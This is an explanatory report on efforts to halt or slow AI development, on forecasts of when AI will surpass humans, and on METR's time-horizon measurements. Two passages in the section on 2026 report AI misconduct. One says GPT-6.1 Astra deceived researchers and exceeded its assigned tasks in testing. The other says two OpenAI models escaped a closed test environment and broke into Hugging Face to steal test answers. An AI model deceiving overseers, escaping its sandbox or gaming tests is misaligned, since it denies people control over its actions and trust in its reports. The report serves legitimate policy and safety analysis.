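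The limit may also slow research without a separate ban on it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Progress for small models was much slower than usually estimated. If that pattern continues, a limit that keeps everyone's runs small would stay effective longer than the eight-month figure implies. It's hard to know how much longer, because nobody has yet limited the size of training runs and observed how researchers responded.

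### What a halt would look like

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed plans to stop or slow AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and people could keep using existing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, about 20 times the proposed limit.

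To verify this, countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered data centres, where inspectors could check their use. They would also track new chips from the factory. The threshold is low because a larger group could reach 10^24 operations much sooner. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach that total, while a thousand would need 29 days.

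Better algorithms would weaken the rule over time. If the required compute halves every eight months, it falls to a sixty-fourth in four years. Sixteen chips could then produce in 28 days what would have taken them five years at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. To enforce this ban, inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

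An international body would carry out inspections, and member states would handle enforcement, starting with measures such as trade restrictions. They could use force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies less on a single number. It proposes that governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and license large training runs. Countries would later pool their most advanced research in one international laboratory. A ban on certain abilities doesn't weaken when algorithms improve, but it is harder to enforce before a model has been trained.

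### Objections and replies

A secret project with a thousand hidden chips could break the limit within a month while using no more power than a hospital. The Soviet Union hid a far larger biological weapons programme for years. Defenders of a halt can reply that breaking the limit is a long way from building superintelligence. To overtake today's best AI systems, a group would need many more chips or much better algorithms, and it would have to find those algorithms without large experiments or open discussion with other researchers. This reply is fairly strong at first, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve.

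A country might obey the agreement for years and then openly defect by expelling the inspectors. If it had 100,000 H100s in its registered data centres, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Other members would know that it had started, and preparing and refining a useful model takes longer than the main run, but they might still have only a few months to respond. Countries could reduce the danger by spreading registered chips across several territories or destroying some of them, but they would be giving up something valuable in return for a promise.

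Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them. The first argument is persuasive against a halt by democracies alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that China has signed. The dispute is therefore about enforcement, which is partly an engineering problem. Better ways of checking remotely what a chip is doing would make such an agreement more credible, and governments could fund that research before they agree on anything else.

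A treaty to stop or slow AI could concentrate power. Inspectors would need access to computers in universities and ordinary businesses, and whoever ran the single international laboratory would control the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters correctly answer that a few companies already control it without any vote, but people can stop using a company's services more easily than they can escape a world authority. The treaty could limit this power by including an end date and dividing control between rival governments, though if the rivals had vetoes, the laboratory might be unable to decide anything.

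**Lost benefits.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A halt would leave existing models in use, but some people would probably die whom more advanced AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 60 million deaths. Since about 8.2 billion people are alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. On these figures, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% and that a halt would remove much of it should favour a halt, but someone who thinks the danger is negligible should oppose it.

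### What governments and companies held back in 2026

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in 2026. US officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. So a government can quickly hold back a finished American product. These measures delayed customers' access, but there is no sign that they stopped either company from training its next model.

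Later in the year OpenAI held back a model itself. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was expected to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

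OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so the company stopped one release but delayed its next advance by only about a month. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a product under heavy competition, but weak evidence that one would give up the technology.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from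 capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

"A six-week delay is very substantial," Amodei wrote, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is small compared with the recent increase in speed. An independent group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At that pace, a company that lost six weeks of every year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

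Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research about 15% of the time, and a 60-day wait about two-thirds of the time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

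### What people only asked for

Most of the year's other calls to slow down asked others to act. In June, Anthropic wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or pausing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's view that democratic governments should set the rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do next.

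The calls grew louder after an accident in OpenAI's testing, in which two of its models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask any company to slow down. This suggests that many people in the industry see verification as a practical obstacle that research could remove. At about the same time, Altman suggested that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

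Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which can help verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one.

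He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He asks Congress to pass a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI self-improvement and the general pace of frontier AI development. Vinge, by contrast, thought that even frightened governments couldn't slow the technology.

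The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's summary of the article adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. It also says that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective because governments can punish banks. The November delay is partial evidence against the charge that Anthropic would only talk, but it doesn't resolve the point about penalties, since Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

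The White House hasn't introduced those penalties. When Trump presented the voluntary safety accord in September, he also backed more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might build some trust but wouldn't limit AI development.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the British Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, and allow independent checks. This is also only a request so far, and Britain will seek support for it when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

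Some campaigners want governments to ban superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before there is another warning. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it. No major government has adopted such a ban.

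The public seems sympathetic. In a poll of American adults that the institute published the same month, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result. The poll also predates the events of 2026 and didn't test how many people would still support a ban that made their medicine or software worse.

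Local opponents of data centres have had more concrete success. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion over about two years. But a developer can often build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, many companies built across the border in Malaysia. Local limits could therefore slow AI as a whole only if enough places adopted them at once.

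### How much gets past the controls

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in benchmark scores. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. If the United States banned its own companies from releasing open-weight models, people could still download a better one from China, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

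The three-month gap is strong evidence that American companies could not keep advanced AI to themselves if they alone slowed down. It is less relevant to a joint halt, because an agreement with China would also cover the company that makes Kimi.

Smugglers also get chips past export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one data centre, 140,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, but the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen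 Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls.

Smuggling on this scale shows that governments can't rely on a sales ban without also tracking where the chips go. It also shows that the controls have some effect, because nobody would pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy from a shop.

### What would show that AI can or cannot be restrained

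Governments could test verification before they agree to any halt. The United States and China could each hide a thousand chips in a country that had agreed to the exercise and see whether a joint team of inspectors found them. If the inspectors regularly failed, a limit near 10^24 operations would depend almost entirely on voluntary compliance. If they usually succeeded within a few weeks, the claim that nobody can enforce an agreement would be much harder to defend.

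Researchers could also track the price of smuggled chips. A price far above the legal one means buyers are having trouble getting enough chips. If the two prices converged while the controls were still in force, the controls would have stopped working. Researchers could also measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls when they use only small training runs. A halving time of several years would make a compute limit useful for decades, while one of a few months would make it nearly useless without a ban on research.

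Anthropic's delay will provide some evidence in January. If rivals used the six weeks to overtake the company and it then dropped its waiting period, that would suggest competition defeats voluntary restraint. It would suggest the opposite if Anthropic lengthened the wait and its competitors adopted one too. There would be much stronger evidence that people can restrain AI if the United States and China both kept a binding limit on training for several years, inspectors found few violations, and no hidden project caught up with the old frontier.

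## What exceeding human abilities means and when forecasters expect it

Governments would not need to halt AI if it were going to level off below human ability on its own. Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will overtake people, partly because they are predicting different kinds of AI.

### From one task to all of humanity

The lowest threshold is beating people at a single task. Machines that can do nothing else have met it. Calculators beat people at arithmetic, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

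Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he distinguishes this from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

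The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a more exact threshold. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so people who get better at their jobs by using AI don't raise the threshold.

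A higher threshold is AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, calls "top-expert-dominating AI." Superintelligence, which is far better than the best experts, is higher still.

The highest threshold is AI that can outdo all of humanity working together. No single person knows how to make a modern chip from raw materials, so a machine could beat every individual expert and still achieve less than the world's scientists and engineers do jointly. Large numbers of copies might close that gap. A hypothetical model that works ten times as fast as a person for all 168 hours of the week would do as much as 42 people working 40 hours each, and 100,000 copies would do as much as 4.2 million people. For comparison, UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. But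 copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they would have to share limited laboratory equipment.

### Hard cases

Systems would reach these thresholds in order only if they were about equally good at everything. A system might prove theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century but be unable to run a small office, because it forgets which supplier it promised to pay and doesn't notice that two employees have stopped speaking. It would have outdone humanity's combined efforts in mathematics but still fall short of minimal AGI, since most people could learn to run the office. A famous proof by an AI is therefore poor evidence that minimal AGI is close.

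The professional threshold also has gaps. A bookkeeping system could beat nine out of ten bookkeepers at 90% of their tasks and still accept forged invoices that a careful trainee would question. It would pass the test, but a sensible employer would still keep a bookkeeper. A flawless system would fail the test if it cost six times as much as a person.

Speed is also hard to fit into these thresholds, which mostly compare quality. An AI accountant that did average work but finished a year's accounts in a minute would not do better work than an expert, but many companies would prefer it. The thresholds can therefore understate how much a fast, cheap and merely competent system would change.

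### Why superhuman AI seems possible

The usual argument that people could build superhuman AI has four premises:

1. Human thought is the work of brains, which are physical systems.
2. Engineers could in principle build another physical system that does the same work.
3. Nothing marks human ability as the highest possible.
4. Machines can run faster than brains, and people can copy and enlarge them.

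Most scientists accept that brains are physical. It is less certain that engineers could build an artificial equivalent, because the brain might depend on details that are extremely hard to reproduce. But they don't have to copy the brain to match its results, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Human brains could probably be improved on. They had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can change state billions of times a second. Games also provide direct evidence that machines can exceed human skill. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. After three days it won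 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The argument is strong, but it doesn't establish when AI will exceed human abilities. Similar reasoning shows that fusion power is possible, because fusion powers the Sun, yet engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station for about seventy years. The argument also doesn't establish that today's neural networks will exceed human abilities.

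### Searle, Boden and Acemoglu

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers could convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, even though the person understands none of the messages or answers. Searle thought a computer could likewise give convincing answers without understanding them.

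One reply to Searle is that the person and rulebook together understand Chinese, even though the person alone doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the forecast doesn't depend on who is right, because every threshold above concerns what a system can do, and Searle assumes that the room's answers are good. A machine that understood nothing could still design a better drug than any chemist. His objection would matter here only if a lack of understanding made machines perform badly, which researchers can test by experiment.

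Boden's objection is more practical. In *Robot says: Whatever*, a 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon, Boden argued that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them. Office managers notice tension in a meeting because they care how it ends. A system that cares about nothing might miss what is important unless someone spells it out. One reply is that training can teach a system to act on what matters to other people, much as a good lawyer pursues a client's goals without sharing them. That seems right for familiar situations, but it's less clear that training can prepare a system for unfamiliar ones.

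The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that if AI learns from data by imitating people, it should end up about as good as they are. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) applies this mainly to tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, such as diagnosing an unusual illness.

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. If three doctors each diagnose correctly 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that learns from thousands of doctors can benefit in a similar way. The gain disappears if all the doctors learned the same error from the same textbook.

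Training on checkable outcomes is a better answer because it doesn't need human examples of success. A program can check a model's proof without having a correct one to compare it with, so it can reward a proof that nobody has found before. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October.

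This refutes the general claim that AI trained on human data can't exceed people, but not Acemoglu's narrower point about tasks without a clear measure of success, which often have no checker. It may take a year to see whether someone managed an office well, and the result depends partly on luck. Human judges can help, since people can often recognise a better plan than they could have written, but their judgement then limits how good the AI can become.

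### Current forecasts

| Who | What AI must do | When they expect it | Their stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Reach minimal AGI | Provisionally, a 65% chance before 2028 | Works at Google DeepMind, which builds AI |
| Demis Hassabis | Match the full range of human mental abilities | By about 2029 | Leads Google DeepMind |
| Panel of superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if it happens this century | Mainly their reputation for accuracy |
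| Panel of experts | The same | 2050, if it happens this century | Mixed, since some work in the AI industry |
| AI Futures Project | Match top experts at virtually all mental tasks | A 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Calls for a pause, and known for an early forecast |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Hosts a podcast largely about AI |
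| Ege Erdil | Automate all work | 2040 | Co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate jobs |

Shane Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, which dates the forecast to 25 November 2026. The Decoder reports that he had earlier expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would then come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

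Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. He expects it at least a few months, and perhaps several years, earlier than Legg's figures suggest. Both men helped to found the same company and can see its unreleased models, so their disagreement suggests that inside knowledge isn't enough to determine when AGI will arrive.

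The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that the milestone would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% closer to 2057 than 2050. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

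The AI Futures Project's nearest forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027. One version of their model gave a median of February 2027, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

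Patel had thought that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but announced a change of mind on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists this among several forecasts that people brought forward that month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

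A forecaster's stake in the outcome doesn't reliably predict the date they give. Google benefits if investors think AGI is near, and the AI Futures Project's call for a pause is more persuasive if AGI is near. But Erdil's company would also benefit from excitement about full automation, and his date is later than Patel's. A stake is a reason to look for the evidence behind a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

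### Why the dates differ

The forecast dates differ partly because the thresholds differ. The superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records on other questions, expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, about 19 years before their date for AGI. They evidently think AI will need many more years to extend from software to every profession. But Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field twenty years before the panel's median expert expects it to beat good professionals, even though Patel's threshold is harder to meet. The two must therefore also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

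Some forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible, so a long government pause wouldn't prove its forecast wrong. The institute didn't ask its panel to exclude such events.

The clearest evidence that question wording affects forecasts comes from surveys AI Impacts has run since 2016. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time needed to put AI to work in the economy, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

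An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two dates therefore makes little sense as a forecast of technology. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of practical obstacles. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, moving from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. These shifts are better evidence that opinions changed than either date is of when machines will reach these abilities.

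Even the Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own questions in the report announced in *Introducing LEAP*. It corrected the report after critics pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later say, not how likely a scenario was. Someone who answers 60% may be 60% sure that the scenario will happen, or may be certain of an unclear outcome that 60% of the panel will call by that name. The 2026 question on AGI does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That agreement could therefore come later if experts are slow to accept the label.

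*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than staff at frontier companies that AI will cause explosive growth by improving itself. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and people who work there see the newest models first. The interviews can't show how much each of these contributes to the difference, and 25 people is a small sample.

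Evidence from 2026 substantially changed some forecasters' predictions. METR found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues called this their biggest reason for expecting a superhuman researcher in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. The institute had finished questioning its panel in May, so the panel's forecast dates don't reflect this evidence.

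In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people reacted too strongly, because the findings concern only AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think the delay will come afterwards, when AI has to learn skills in fields where data is scarce or success is hard to check. Faster AI research gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to assuming that AI that is superhuman at research will become superhuman at everything else, though such an AI might also be good at finding ways to learn those skills.

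These forecasts should have wide error bars because they can move by years within a single year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did.

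### How earlier forecasts did

Two early long-range forecasts of AI were wrong. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Some famous recent predictions were premature as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and judged that only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five is a small sample, and the site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 also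 missed, but it was not absurd, at least for Anthropic, which put the figure for its own code at 80% by June 2026.

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Advances that the leaders promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

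The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* took place in December 2024. According to Todd, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, AI was solving hundreds of long-standing problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027.

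An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best AI at the end of the year. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, though with a very wide margin of error, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours within weeks of making it (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

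*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The team considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. That is unusually accurate for such a detailed forecast, but they were grading their own work.

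This record is a good reason to move the slow forecasts earlier, especially for tasks that computers can check. It is weaker evidence about minimal AGI or the professions, because most of these predictions were about test scores and revenue over a year or two. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

### What would count against the expectation

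A missed forecast date could not refute the claim that superhuman AI is possible, but the claim would become much less plausible if developers increased their compute a thousandfold over the coming decades and AI still got no better than the people it learned from, except on tasks where a program could check the answers. That would suggest Acemoglu had identified a lasting limit.

The dated forecasts are easier to test. If leading companies still depended on human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's main prediction would have failed, provided that nobody had deliberately slowed development. If top-expert-dominating AI hadn't arrived by then, that would be weaker evidence against the project's forecast, because the project gives it only about an even chance. Suppose someone finds two views equally credible, one that gives a 50% chance of such AI by that date and one that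 gives 2%. If it doesn't arrive, their confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to about 34%.

Researchers could test Legg's forecast with the small office by having AI systems and ordinary office managers run similar offices for six months without help. Customers and staff would judge the results without being told who was in charge. If the best AI systems of 2028 regularly did worse than the ordinary managers, then even if those systems had proved theorems, minimal AGI would not have arrived on time.

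Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. If the best methods of 2030 failed, that would count against his forecast, though he could reasonably reply that too little text survives from before 1911 to train a modern model.

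## How current AI compares with human performance

In 2026 AI settled mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but the best models still couldn't do ordinary assignments at a small research group to its employees' standard. Whether AI will become superhuman at most things depends on why its abilities are so uneven and whether the weak areas are catching up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

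Most test scores are a poor guide to how an AI compares with a person, because they don't measure how hard the questions are for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure based on human working time. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one expert an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent attempts each task six times.

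METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and k is 0.6. The curve then predicts that it will succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 24 minutes.

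A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's tasks come with all the information needed to do them, so two hours is roughly what a capable new hire would take. Someone who already knew the project might need much less, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and an agent may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

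### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used more tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

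The table extends each of these rates from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours), which takes about 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from a one-week to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 years |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

So a year-long horizon would arrive in about mid-2028 if the latest rate continued, and in early 2030 at the original rate. The latest rate is slower than the 89-day doubling time METR reported in January, so the update isn't evidence of a further speed-up, though the two estimates use different tasks. These dates also leave out any acceleration from AI doing AI research. Cotra (2026) thinks this acceleration could compound very quickly (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

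### How much the trend can tell us

The horizon is least certain on long tasks, where it matters most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on this set, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are also estimates, so the figure of "about a working week" depends heavily on guesses about how long a person would need.

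The statistical method affects horizon estimates more as fewer tasks remain that models can't do. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake. The fix lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for earlier models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, suggests that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, even when it comes from a couple of attempts or a guess. The reanalysis allowed for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between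 experts could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

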